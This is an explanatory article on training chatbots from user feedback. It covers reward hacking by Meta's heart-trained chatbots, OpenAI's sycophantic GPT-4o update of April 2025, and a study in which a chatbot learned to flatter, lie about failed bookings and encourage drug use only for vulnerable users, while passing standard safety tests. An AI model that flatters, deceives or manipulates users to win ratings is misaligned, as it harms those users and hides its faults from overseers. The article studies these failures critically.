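The first term is the average reward of the chatbot's answers. The model in training is π_θ, which gives a probability to every possible answer, and π_ref is the model it started from. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalized. Without this penalty, the chatbot could drift into text that the reward model scores highly but no person would want to read.

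Han and colleagues combined three reward models. Two came from annotators' judgements, with weights of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety. The third, the heart model, had a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. For each prompt, the chatbot wrote four answers and trained on the best one. The team then randomly assigned users to the three resulting chatbots, each of which received at least a million prompts.

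| Weight on hearts | Replies that got a heart | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100% | | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | 0.110% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.128% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users sent up to 28 per cent more hearts to the chatbots trained on them, with the largest increases in role-play, relationship support and companionship. These chatbots used more exclamation marks, asked about half as many follow-up questions and often said goodbye. People tend to leave a heart as they end a conversation, so messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to have one. The chatbot with the largest weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was typing gibberish, and one high-scoring reply answered a greeting with "It was nice chatting with you."

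Researchers call this reward hacking, which means raising the score without doing what the score was supposed to measure. The man might have been glad of a chatbot that said goodnight and asked fewer questions. But this chatbot had learned to say farewell because farewells got hearts, without learning to let people go when they wanted to leave.

### Thumbs without pairs

Most users who click thumbs up or thumbs down have seen only one answer, so they aren't comparing it with another. In early 2024 this was an obstacle to training a chatbot directly on users' ratings. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the leading way to train without a separate reward model, still needed pairs of answers to compare. Ethayarajh and colleagues proposed a method that needs only single answers labelled good or bad. They called it Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman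 and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and usually feel losses more strongly.

KTO first measures how much more likely an answer has become during training:

r = log( π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

If the new model is twice as likely as the old one to give the answer, r is log 2, or about 0.69. The method then assigns the answer a value:

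v = λ_D σ(β(r − z₀)) after a thumbs up

v = λ_U σ(β(z₀ − r)) after a thumbs down

Training raises the average of v, so it pushes r up for answers that people liked and down for answers they disliked. The reference point z₀ estimates how far the model has drifted from where it started, so an answer gains value only by becoming more likely than that drift would make it. β controls how quickly the value levels off. The weights λ_D and λ_U control how much a thumbs up and a thumbs down count, which helps when one is much more common than the other.

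KTO matched or beat DPO in models with between 1 billion and 30 billion parameters (weights). In one test it still did so after the researchers discarded 90 per cent of the good examples. However, they made most of their data by splitting comparisons into one good answer and one bad one. The experiments show that a model can learn without pairs, but not whether users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are worth learning from.

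Because σ is nearly flat at both ends, an answer whose r is already very high or very low has almost no effect on training. Ethayarajh and colleagues see this mainly as an advantage, because such an example may be a mistaken click, though they admit that the method could also ignore hard examples that matter. Suppose a round of training has already made flattering answers far more likely than before. Their r is now high, so a thumbs down from one of the few users who object to the flattery would have little effect, even though it isn't a mistake.

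Researchers still use the idea. *SLIME* (2026) describes KTO as able to handle data with far fewer good examples than bad. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) applies it to models that refine a whole passage over several steps instead of writing it word by word.

### When two rewards disagree

Companies rarely train on thumbs alone. They add them to other rewards, and the result then depends on the weights. Suppose a user tells a chatbot that he plans to put his savings into a friend's restaurant. One possible answer challenges the plan and another flatters him. The primary reward, which reflects things like accuracy and usefulness, gives the challenging answer 0.8 and the flattering one 0.5. A model of users' thumbs gives them 0.5 and 0.9. (All these numbers are invented.)

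If thumbs have weight w and the primary reward has weight 1 − w, the totals are

Challenging: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.5w = 0.8 − 0.3w

Flattering: 0.5(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.5 + 0.4w

The two answers score equally when 0.3 = 0.7w, so the flattering answer wins once w exceeds about 0.43. More generally, if the challenging answer leads by a on the primary reward and trails by b on thumbs, the flattering answer wins when w is greater than a / (a + b). Thumbs can therefore decide the outcome with less than half the weight if b is larger than a.

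With the penalty for moving away from the starting model, the chatbot does best by giving each answer a probability proportional to π_ref(y | x) × exp(total / β), so it shifts gradually from one answer to the other instead of switching suddenly at 0.43. The last column below assumes that the two answers are the only ones possible, that they start out equally likely, and that β is 0.1.

| w | Challenging total | Flattering total | How often the chatbot flatters |
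|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 5% |
| 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 17% |
| 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 45% |
| 0.6 | 0.62 | 0.74 | 77% |

At a weight of 0.4, the challenging answer still gets the higher combined reward, but the chatbot flatters the user nearly half the time. A company that checked only which answer scored higher would miss this problem.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI ran into a problem of this kind in April 2025 and published a post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on May 2. It had made five major updates to GPT-4o since launching it in ChatGPT a year earlier, mostly to the model's personality and helpfulness. For each update, staff often test many small training changes separately and then combine them in one model. The training rewards cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow OpenAI's published rules for its models, and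 whether users like them.

The April update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the influence of its primary reward, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

The new model mostly did well in the standard tests before launch. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which a small group of users gets the new model and the company compares their behaviour with everyone else's. The measures in such tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two answers and patterns of use. The users who got the new model seemed to like it.

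Some of the expert testers who talk to each model before its release said this one's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but the hands-on testing didn't explicitly cover it, and some testers were more worried about the change in tone and style. None of the checks required before launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI was researching emotional reliance but hadn't yet made that work part of the launch process.

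The company launched the update because of the positive signals from users, despite a few people's unease. It later described this decision as "the wrong call".

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24 and finished the next day. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI watched early usage and feedback for two days, and by Sunday it was clear something had gone wrong. Late that night staff changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

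OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, including deception and personality, as possible reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It said it would give more weight to hands-on testing, add tests for sycophancy to the launch process, improve its other tests, and consider an opt-in trial phase for users who want to give direct feedback. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations. It had not announced this update in advance because it expected the change to be fairly subtle.

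Semafor's *ChatGPT’s latest model ‘noticeably more sycophantic’* (2025) reported that the sycophancy seemed to stem from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI was more cautious, saying in its early assessment that each change had looked beneficial individually but that several may have contributed once combined. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence that memory did so broadly.

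The restaurant example shows how two changes can each pass a test alone but fail it together. Suppose w starts at 0.30, where the challenging answer wins by 0.71 to 0.62. Raising w to 0.35 leaves it ahead, by 0.695 to 0.64. Suppose a different change makes the primary reward more lenient, raising the score it gives the flattering answer from 0.5 to 0.6. With w at 0.30, the challenging answer still wins, by 0.71 to 0.69. But if the company makes both changes, the flattering answer wins by 0.705 to 0.695.

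The post-mortem doesn't report any experiment in which OpenAI removed one change at a time and retrained the model, the natural way to find out how much the thumbs ratings contributed. The rollback didn't end the flattery. Allan Brooks asked ChatGPT about pi on May 6, about a week after OpenAI restored the previous version, and ChatGPT flattered him for the next three weeks, so the withdrawn update probably wasn't the cause.

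### What companies have said about ratings since

OpenAI published its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, while it was still working out what had happened. The company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. It also listed thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among the ways it teaches its models to apply its principles, so these ratings may have influenced training before April. According to the AI newsletter Interconnects, OpenAI was probably using feedback data indirectly.

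In August 2025, OpenAI wrote that it had "changed how we use feedback" and was improving how it measures usefulness over the long term. That could mean it had stopped using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward, gave them less weight, or filtered them differently. Measuring satisfaction over a longer period would detect regrets that come quickly, but not a belief that lasts for weeks, as Brooks's did.

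Nie and colleagues at Meta concluded that models of users' reactions were unsuitable as a direct reward in reinforcement learning, and gave four reasons.

- People often skip the thumbs up when a chatbot asks a clarifying question and press it on the final answer, so a model trained on thumbs prefers long answers to questions.
- People tend to press thumbs up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and good wishes are common, so the model learns to flatter. The researchers compare this to the sycophancy at OpenAI.
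- The balance of positive and negative ratings differs between uses, such as romantic role-play and making images, so the model can score well by recognising the use and ignoring the quality of the answer.
- The model gives too much weight to how happy the user already was before the latest reply.

The first of these matters a great deal when users report harm. If a user says "Talking to you made me feel worse," the chatbot should ask what they mean, but training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would make it less likely to ask.

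The team had also seen the effects of training a model too hard on a reward. For the twelfth version, a reward model trained on user conversations scored the new answers above the old ones 70.7 per cent of the time, while one trained on internal conversations did so only 43.7 per cent of the time. Real users' depth of engagement fell by 2.9 per cent with the new version, which also used far more emojis. The researchers now treat a score above 65 per cent as a warning. They use thumbs up only as one of several scores for picking good training examples, which gives the chatbot less opportunity to exploit them.

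The project's stated aim was engagement, and the annotators who supplied the main reward ranked answers by how engaging they were. Meta's researchers moved away from thumbs because thumbs were a poor guide to engagement, not to protect users' welfare. A chatbot trained this way could be much harder to exploit and still be very hard for our man to leave. After the April update, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz similarly accused OpenAI of "optimizing for engagement", in comments that Semafor quoted.

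### Training on users who can be manipulated

Five months before the GPT-4o update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested how harmful training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings could be. One language model wrote the opening situations, and others played the users and gave the ratings. The researchers used KTO to train the chatbot, a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, on its best-rated and worst-rated conversations with these simulated users, then repeated the process with new conversations.

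| Situation | What got good ratings | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| A user wants to take drugs, steal or hurt someone | Support for the plan | To encourage it, sometimes with advice on how |
| A user wants a ticket, but the booking tool fails | Not hearing about the error | To claim that the booking had worked, or put the user off the trip |
| A user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Going ahead, which the simulated user then enjoyed | To leave out the drawbacks |
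| A user asks about politics | Agreement | To agree with even extreme views |

The chatbot had already gone through safety training, and at first it behaved well in almost all of these conversations. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, learned it too.

Most real people who tell a chatbot about their drug problem would not reward it for encouraging their drug use. The researchers therefore reran the first situation with a mixed population. A small group of simulated users, whose background notes suggested that they were gullible or over-reliant on the chatbot, gave good ratings for harmful encouragement, while the rest gave good ratings for sound advice. Even when the vulnerable group made up only 2 per cent of users, the chatbot learned to give them harmful encouragement and everyone else appropriate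 advice. This also happened when the notes didn't indicate that these users were gullible.

This is possible because training changes the probability of an answer *given the conversation*. A chatbot that flattered everyone would get worse ratings from the 98 per cent, but one that can tell the two groups apart gets good ratings from both, and the reward does not discourage it from treating them differently.

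The safeguards did less than the researchers expected. They mixed ordinary safety training into every round, up to three quarters of the data, but the chatbot still encouraged drug use. The extra training improved its results on standard safety tests, which made it look safer than it was. They also had another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often reduced the harm, but no version of the filter was clearly the best, and the chatbot could still learn harmful behaviour from borderline conversations that the filter let through. In the booking task, the filter stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but the chatbot learned instead to talk people out of travelling, for instance by asking if they really wanted to go to New York in this weather. That behaviour is much harder to recognise as a fault.

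Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change from the original model, even for the most harmful chatbots. When only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, there was no difference at all. The tests don't contain the cues that trigger manipulation, so the chatbot responds as it does to users it doesn't manipulate.

An important weakness of the experiment is that the researchers wrote the instructions that told simulated users what to reward, and they concede that the setup in which users enjoyed the harmful choice was unrealistic. The results therefore show what a model will learn if some users rate this way, but not how many people do, since the researchers chose the 2 per cent figure rather than estimating it. Still, users rated Claude conversations with signs of adopted false beliefs above average, which suggests that at least some real ratings reward the wrong thing.

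The effects were milder in Meta's later experiments with real users. The chatbots trained on hearts became bubblier and said goodbye too often, but Han and colleagues report nothing like the encouragement of drug use. Their chatbots also had separate rewards for helpfulness and safety, which should have made extreme behaviour less likely. But Han and colleagues broke their results down only by type of conversation, which would not reveal a chatbot that treated one user in fifty differently from the rest. The GPT-4o update comes closer to what Williams and colleagues had feared, since real users gave good ratings to a model that was validating doubts and fuelling anger. This behaviour was widespread enough for OpenAI to notice within days, but it might have lasted much longer if the model had behaved this way only with the most vulnerable users.

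### Using ratings to find faults

Ratings can reasonably be defended because they often reveal faults. OpenAI says in its post-mortem that a thumbs down usually means something went wrong, and user feedback was part of the evidence that led it to withdraw the update. Han and colleagues found that their heart model, applied to a fixed set of 10,000 prompts, predicted very well which of ten chatbots would get more hearts from real users (a correlation of 0.95). They also argue that paid annotators follow rules written by researchers and may not want what ordinary users want. A company that ignored ratings would have to rely on its own staff's idea of a good answer.

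This argument supports looking at ratings more strongly than it supports training on them. Ratings that are right nine times in ten can still make a bad reward, because training pushes the model toward whatever scores highly, and high scores are often easiest to get where the ratings are wrong. When ratings are used to find faults, a wrong one does little harm, because the person who checks the conversation finds nothing amiss.

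A company could also use ratings as a small part of the reward. In Meta's test, a weight of 0.1 increased hearts by 9.7 per cent and lowered the helpfulness score by 4 per cent, and the researchers saw no obvious reward hacking. That may well be worth it for a chatbot that helps with recipes. But the safe weight depends on how strongly the other rewards discourage flattery, which nobody knows exactly and which can change with the next update. The gains were largest in relationship support and companionship, where people are least able to judge in the moment whether an answer is good for them, so it would make sense to leave ratings out of the reward for those conversations first.

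A company that doesn't train on ratings still selects for approval, only more slowly, if it repeatedly launches whichever model gets the best ratings. In April, OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings both in training and as one sign that the training had worked, so it was likely to miss the fault that the reward had introduced. Han and colleagues suggest using their heart model to stop any release that would lower users' satisfaction, alongside checks on helpfulness, accuracy and safety. A less sycophantic successor to GPT-4o might have failed the satisfaction check.

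Under a sounder rule, a cluster of thumbs down would be a reason to investigate, and so would a sudden rise in thumbs up, especially in conversations about health, money or relationships. Neither should determine what the chatbot learns. Someone has to read a sample of the conversations, including highly rated ones, and decide what a better answer would have been. This review is slow and expensive, and the reviewer has to rely on what the user wrote.

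## How written complaints become training data

Language models can read far more conversations than human reviewers can, so researchers have started using the models to find complaints in chat logs and turn them into training signal. Some methods keep only the fact that a user was unhappy, while others also use what the user wrote.

One invented complaint will serve to compare them. Late one evening a woman tells a chatbot that her manager has humiliated her again and that she wants help resigning by email before she goes to bed. The chatbot replies, "Good for you. That takes courage. Here is a draft." For the next hour she tells it more about the manager, and it agrees with all of it. She sends the email. Two days later she goes back to the conversation and types:

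> You kept agreeing with me when I needed someone to stop me.

This complaint is much clearer than "Talking to you made me feel worse", because she describes what the chatbot did and what she needed from it. She still doesn't say which reply harmed her or how the chatbot should have stopped her.

### Finding complaints in chat logs

The woman didn't press a button, so software has to find her sentence. Her sentence is implicit feedback, meaning approval or dissatisfaction that people express in conversation without being asked. People leave far more text that might contain such feedback than ratings. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) followed 372 users of Cider Chat, a chat tool for software developers, for nine weeks. They rated 0.6 per cent of the tool's answers, and about 2 per cent of conversations included a rating. About 67 per cent of conversations had at least one follow-up message,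 which software could score for sentiment.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, sort implicit feedback into five categories:

- The user repeats or rephrases the request.
- The user points out a mistake and says how to fix it ("No, I wanted...").
- The user points out a mistake without saying how to fix it ("That's incorrect").
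- The user asks for something the answer should have included, or asks if the chatbot is sure.
- The user thanks or praises the chatbot.

The woman's complaint belongs in the second category, although it is only loosely a correction. *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses a longer list, with nine signs of dissatisfaction and nine of satisfaction. The signs of satisfaction include gratitude, praise, humour and personal details. Someone who spends an hour confiding in a flattering chatbot could easily show all four before she complains.

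Automatic detection of feedback makes many mistakes. One of Don-Yehiya's team read 300 conversations and found 101 pieces of feedback. The language model Mixtral flagged 134 passages in the same conversations, and 58 of them were correct, a precision of 43 per cent. It found a little under 60 per cent of the feedback the human reader found. Some of its errors were debatable, and it never confused praise with criticism.

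Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, got better results by giving GPT-4o-mini worked examples. It found 69 per cent of the feedback in short excerpts. When it had to label every user message in whole conversations, which is closer to what a company would need, it found only 36 per cent, and 61 per cent of what it flagged was right. Two of the researchers also disagreed on some messages, with a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.70 on whether a message contained feedback and 0.60 on which kind it was.

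Even a detector that finds the woman's sentence may attach it to the wrong reply. Liu and colleagues treat each piece of feedback as a comment on the chatbot's latest message, which they list as a limitation of their study. The woman wrote "kept agreeing", so she is complaining about the whole hour. If the chatbot's last message was "Good luck! You deserve better", a program that follows this rule will record her complaint as being about that message alone.

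### Why estimates of its frequency differ so much

Estimates of how often users give implicit feedback range from about 4 per cent of messages to nearly all of them, even for the same collection of conversations, WildChat. Its users got free access to OpenAI's models in exchange for sharing their logs. Shi and colleagues used GPT-4 to look for feedback in nearly 150,000 of the longer conversations. They found dissatisfaction in 4.4 per cent of messages, satisfaction in 3.7 per cent of conversations, and one or the other in 12.8 per cent of conversations. Liu and colleagues read 34 WildChat conversations themselves and found feedback in 30 of the 34 second messages from users, and in 85 of the 86 messages from the fifth onwards.

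Much of this gap comes from the definition of feedback. Liu and colleagues count "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" as negative feedback, because it implies that the first plot was incomplete. By that standard, most of what people type while working on something with a chatbot is feedback. Liu and colleagues also read the messages themselves, whereas Shi and colleagues relied on a model, and models miss a lot.

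The choice of conversations matters too. Liu's WildChat sample was small, and its conversations had about six user messages each. The team took a second sample from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a set of a million conversations, mostly from people testing chatbots against each other. They reused conversations in which Don-Yehiya's team had already found feedback, so this sample can't show how common feedback is in general.

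The share of conversations found to contain feedback can also depend on which conversations are counted. Don-Yehiya and colleagues ran their detector on LMSYS-Chat-1M and found feedback in 115,312 conversations. That is 34 per cent of the conversations long enough to contain any, but less than 12 per cent of the full million.

These percentages don't measure how many people an AI system has harmed. In the 300 conversations Don-Yehiya's team read, 61 of the 101 pieces of feedback were rephrasings or requests for clarification. If the woman had never reopened the conversation, the logs of her evening would have contained an hour of friendly messages and no complaint.

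### Labelling the reply as bad

Once software has found the complaint, a company can use it in at least five ways.

| Method | What the model trains on | What survives of the complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling | The old reply, marked as bad | That she was unhappy |
| Rewriting | A new reply | Whatever the rewriter took from it |
| Conditioning | Her request, the old reply and her complaint | All her words |
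| Self-distillation | The old reply, with a score for each word | Its effect on those scores |
| Principles | Replies that follow a written rule | A general rule |

Labelling keeps only whether the user's feedback was positive or negative and drops the wording. The input is the user's request, the chatbot's reply and the user's complaint. The detector marks the complaint as negative, and the software transfers that mark to the reply. A method such as KTO, which learns from single answers labelled good or bad, then makes the reply less likely.

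The probabilities of all possible replies must add up to 1, so when the old reply becomes less probable, other replies must become more probable. The increase might go to a reply that asks her to wait until morning, but it might equally go to a flat refusal or to the same agreement in different words.

When Don-Yehiya's team trained models on the feedback they had collected, they mostly used the praise. They fine-tuned three small models on 8,448 answers that users had praised, and a human judge preferred the fine-tuned models to the originals between 69 and 81.5 per cent of the time. But the originals had not yet been trained as assistants, so almost any decent set of chat answers might have helped. This version of the method would have discarded the woman's complaint because it trained only on praised answers.

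Liu and colleagues used KTO to train two models on both praise and complaints. They tested the results on MT-Bench, which has 80 short two-part questions, and on WildBench, which has longer and harder questions from real users. GPT-4 graded the answers on both. Vicuna-7B, which was already an assistant, hardly improved on MT-Bench (from 6.09 to 6.15 at best) and got worse on WildBench (from 26.0 to 24.3 at best). Mistral-7B started much lower and mostly improved.

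### Rewriting the reply

A company could instead have a second model, usually a stronger one, write the reply that the woman should have received. The second model sees her request, the old reply and her complaint. The company then fine-tunes the chatbot on her original request paired with the new reply. It leaves out the complaint because the chatbot needs to learn to give a better reply before anyone complains. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods that learn from feedback in words, cites 2023 work by Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues as an early example.

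The new reply might be "I'll help you write it, but could it wait until morning? You can't take it back once you've sent it." or "I'm not able to help with this tonight." Both respond to her complaint, and the rewriting model chooses between them. The chatbot will then tend to answer other people the same way, including those who have been planning to resign for months.

The timing of the complaint may also have led the software to attach it to "Good luck! You deserve better", which the assistant wrote after she had sent the email. In that case, the second model will rewrite a reply that could not have stopped her, however carefully it was worded.

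Shi and colleagues built 20,281 training examples. GPT-4 summarised what each user seemed to want, then wrote a new answer using that summary as its instructions. Because some users wanted harmful things, the team added "The response should be safe" to the instructions. Each example pairs an old answer with the new one, which is marked as better.

When the team checked a sample, GPT-4 judged that the new answers fitted the summaries better than the old ones did in over 70 per cent of cases. GPT-4 had also written the summaries and the new answers, so the check shows that it could follow its own reading of the feedback, but is weaker evidence that the users would have been satisfied.

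### Training on the complaint itself

In *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025) object to turning comments into numbers. "The response is redundant but correct" and "The response is compact but has many typos" might both become a score of 0.8, although they describe opposite faults, so their method keeps the comment as text.

Each training example contains a request, an answer and a comment on the answer. The software encloses the comment in special markers, puts it before the request, and trains the model to produce the answer the comment was about. In the woman's case, the model's input would be "You kept agreeing with me when I needed someone to stop me", followed by her request, and it would learn to produce "Good for you. That takes courage."

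That looks backwards, because the model practises the very reply she objected to. What it learns, though, is which answers go with which comments. When someone uses the chatbot later, the software puts a favourable comment in front of the request, such as "You stopped me when I needed it", and the model produces an answer likely to earn it. In an ideal case, the trained model follows

π(y | x, c) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × p(c | x, y)

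Here π_ref is the original model, and p(c | x, y) is the chance that answer y would receive comment c. This is Bayes' rule again. In an example with invented numbers, the original model has three possible replies to the woman, and the wanted comment is "You stopped me when I needed it".

| Reply | Original probability | Chance of the wanted comment | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
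| Agree and draft the email | 0.7 | 0.01 | 0.007 | 9% |
| Ask her to wait until morning | 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.060 | 78% |
| Refuse to help | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.010 | 13% |

The model can learn this only if its training data contains enough comments about being stopped or not stopped, or if it can infer one from the other. Luo and colleagues rely on that inference, since language models have already learned a good deal about how such sentences relate. In a second stage, the model writes answers to prompts that begin with a favourable comment, receives new comments on those answers, and trains on the results.

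The team tested the method mainly on mathematics and reasoning, starting from a model with 7 billion parameters. The model's average score on five mathematics tests rose from 27.0 to 28.8 per cent after the first stage and to 38.7 per cent after the second. A standard reinforcement learning method that used numerical scores reached 38.4 per cent. Another model, GPT-5-nano, wrote all the comments, some in the style of an expert reviewer and some in the looser style of an ordinary user. The rougher comments were still useful. In a comparison with shorter training settings, user-style comments led to a score of 32.8 per cent and reviewer-style ones to 35.3 per cent.

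Accuracy on one mathematics test fell from 68.5 to 17.1 per cent when a thoroughly negative comment preceded the question. The model had learned to do badly on request, so a chatbot trained on complaints about flattery could presumably also flatter on request, and whoever chose the comment would control whether it did. When the favourable comments included praise for being concise, the model's answers got shorter, the shorter answers received more of that praise, and training became unstable. Praise for being gentle or supportive might produce a similar loop.

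### Using the next message to score each word

A chatbot often improves its answer after a user complains. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) use this to train the model to respond initially more as it would after reading the complaint. Because the model acts as its own teacher, this is a form of self-distillation.

The input is the conversation so far x, the chatbot's reply y and the user's next message o. The software first records how probable the model finds each token (a word or part of a word) of its own reply. Then it adds the user's next message to the prompt, with an instruction to use it as a guide, and has the model calculate the probabilities of the same tokens again. The score for token i is

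Aᵢ = log [ π(yᵢ | x, o, y before i) / π(yᵢ | x, y before i) ]

A negative score means that the token looks like a mistake in hindsight, and training makes it less likely. A positive score makes it more likely. Suppose the model gave "Good" in "Good for you" a probability of 0.30 before it was given the woman's complaint and 0.03 afterwards. The score is log 0.1, or about −2.3. If "Here" in "Here is a draft" went from 0.50 to 0.45, its score is only about −0.1. The model would learn to drop the congratulations and keep the draft, without anyone labelling or rewriting the answer. These numbers are invented, but the paper gives a similar example in which a user asks for a yes or no and complains about getting a full sentence, and the superfluous words get the low scores.

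The team trained four models on about 50,000 such exchanges from 14,000 WildChat conversations, which Shi and colleagues had selected because they contained feedback. Qwen3-8B improved modestly on all five tests, for instance from 49.3 to 51.9 per cent on a general test of answer quality and from 62.5 to 63.3 on a test of knowledge. A smaller model improved more on the test of answer quality but got slightly worse at mathematics and coding. When the next message was unrelated to the reply, the scores were close to zero, so a change of subject did little damage.

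This method works less well for our example because it learns from every message, including the grateful ones. The woman may have written "You're the only one who gets it" several times during that hour, and each time the method could make the agreeable reply before it more likely. Her one complaint would have to outweigh all of those messages. The complaint would also apply only to the reply just before it, and in these experiments the software kept at most the last five messages of context, so most of the hour could be missing.

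The method can also adapt a model to one person. One simulated user liked short, casual summaries, and after only 50 exchanges judges preferred the adapted model to the original more than 85 per cent of the time. When the user's taste reversed, the model soon adapted again. This speed is useful for summaries, but a model could learn just as quickly that a particular user likes agreement. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that the method can't by itself distinguish harmless feedback from attempts to steer the model towards unsafe or manipulative behaviour. They suggest adding principles to the prompt to guide how the model interprets feedback.

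### Turning complaints into principles

A company could also have a model turn complaints into principles in plain language. ConstitutionMaker is an early tool of this kind. From the woman's sentence a model might derive any of these:

- Disagree with users more often.
- Before helping with something that is hard to undo, mention what could go wrong.
- Try to talk people out of resigning by email.

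The first would annoy people who are right, and the third wouldn't help someone about to lend money to a stranger. The second seems best, but the sentence alone isn't enough to confirm that. A model could compare her complaint with similar ones to see what they have in common.

The company can then add the principle to the chatbot's standing instructions, which takes effect immediately and does not change the model's weights. To change the weights, the company can use the principle to write or select answers for training. Tayal and colleagues describe one such method, Constitutional AI, in which written safety principles determine which answers a model trains on.

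A principle can also guide a judge's choice between answers. Shi and colleagues found that, without guidance, GPT-4 often chose the model's ordinary answer over the one written to suit the user. When they gave it a summary of the user's wishes as a checklist, its choices fitted those wishes better. A judge of the reply to the woman might need a similar checklist, since without one it could easily mistake a warm, well-written draft for the better answer.

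The main advantage of a principle is that people can read it before training. The company could show the woman the second principle and ask whether it was what she meant. It could also show her a rewritten reply, but that wouldn't tell her how far the company intended to generalise from it. The model might still not follow the principle, so someone would have to test the result.

### Whether the content of complaints helps

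Liu and colleagues tested whether the words of a complaint add anything useful beyond a label. They collected a thousand exchanges each from LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat in which the user had given negative feedback on an answer. GPT-4o-mini, a better model than most of those in the logs, then wrote two new answers to each request, one after seeing only the request and the other after also seeing the old answer and the user's feedback.

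A reward model compared the answers, with and without access to the feedback. In the table, the first figure in each cell is for LMSYS-Chat-1M and the second is for WildChat.

| Comparison | Judge saw the feedback | Judge did not see it |
|---|---|---|
| Answer from scratch beat the old answer | 81% / 89% | 86% / 90% |
| Answer using the feedback beat the old answer | 89% / 84% | 61% / 46% |
| Answer using the feedback beat the answer from scratch | 48% / 44% | 19% / 9% |

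The better model nearly always improved on the old answer when the judge was shown what the user had wanted. Even then, the feedback gave it no advantage over answering from scratch. When the judge was shown only the original request, it strongly preferred the answers written without the feedback.

Next the team fine-tuned Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B on 20,000 new answers of each kind.

| Logs and model | MT-Bench, from scratch | MT-Bench, using feedback | WildBench, from scratch | WildBench, using feedback |
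|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS, Vicuna | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
| LMSYS, Mistral | 5.87 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| WildChat, Vicuna | 6.38 | 6.86 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| WildChat, Mistral | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Using the feedback raised the MT-Bench score in three of four cases but lowered the WildBench score in all four. Choosing requests that had drawn complaints didn't help on WildBench either, since training on new answers to randomly chosen requests did at least as well.

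Liu and colleagues offer two possible explanations. Training on feedback may help with easy questions but not hard ones. Or a model that has learned to guess at unspoken wishes may follow explicit instructions less closely, and WildBench questions tend to spell out exactly what the user wants.

If the second explanation is right, it matters a great deal for complaints about harm. The woman asked for a resignation email, and her complaint is that she needed something she hadn't asked for. A model that learned from her would sometimes do less than users request, or do something else first, so it would score lower on a benchmark that rewards following instructions. It might also be worse for other users, many of whom only want the email. A lower WildBench score would therefore be a reason to check how training on her complaint had affected other users, but it wouldn't show that the training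 had failed.

The study also gives a reason to be careful with praise. Requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average in both sets of logs. The researchers read examples and found users praising the chatbot for complying with requests it should have refused. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, many of these users were trying to get past the model's safeguards and used praise to encourage more such answers. A method that promotes praised answers would therefore reinforce some of the worst ones. The woman who thanked the chatbot didn't intend this, but her thanks would have had a similar effect.

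### Whether the judges can see the improvement

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) dispute the conclusion that the content of feedback adds little. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, they argue that feedback does improve answers and that automatic judges fail to detect the improvement. To show this, they needed answers with known errors. They took 500 difficult requests, mostly about mathematics and code, with good answers from OpenAI's model o3, and had another model plant four kinds of error in the answers. For example, it might delete a condition from a database command, so that the command erased every user account instead of only the inactive ones. The same model wrote feedback at three levels of detail. Two other models, one large and one small, then tried to improve the damaged answers.

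| Feedback | Large model fixed the error | Small model fixed the error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| Only that the answer is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What the problem is | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

This table separates polarity from content better than anything in the earlier study. A bare "that's wrong" helps, naming the problem helps more, and saying how to fix it helps most, especially for the small model. The woman's complaint falls between naming the problem and saying how to fix it.

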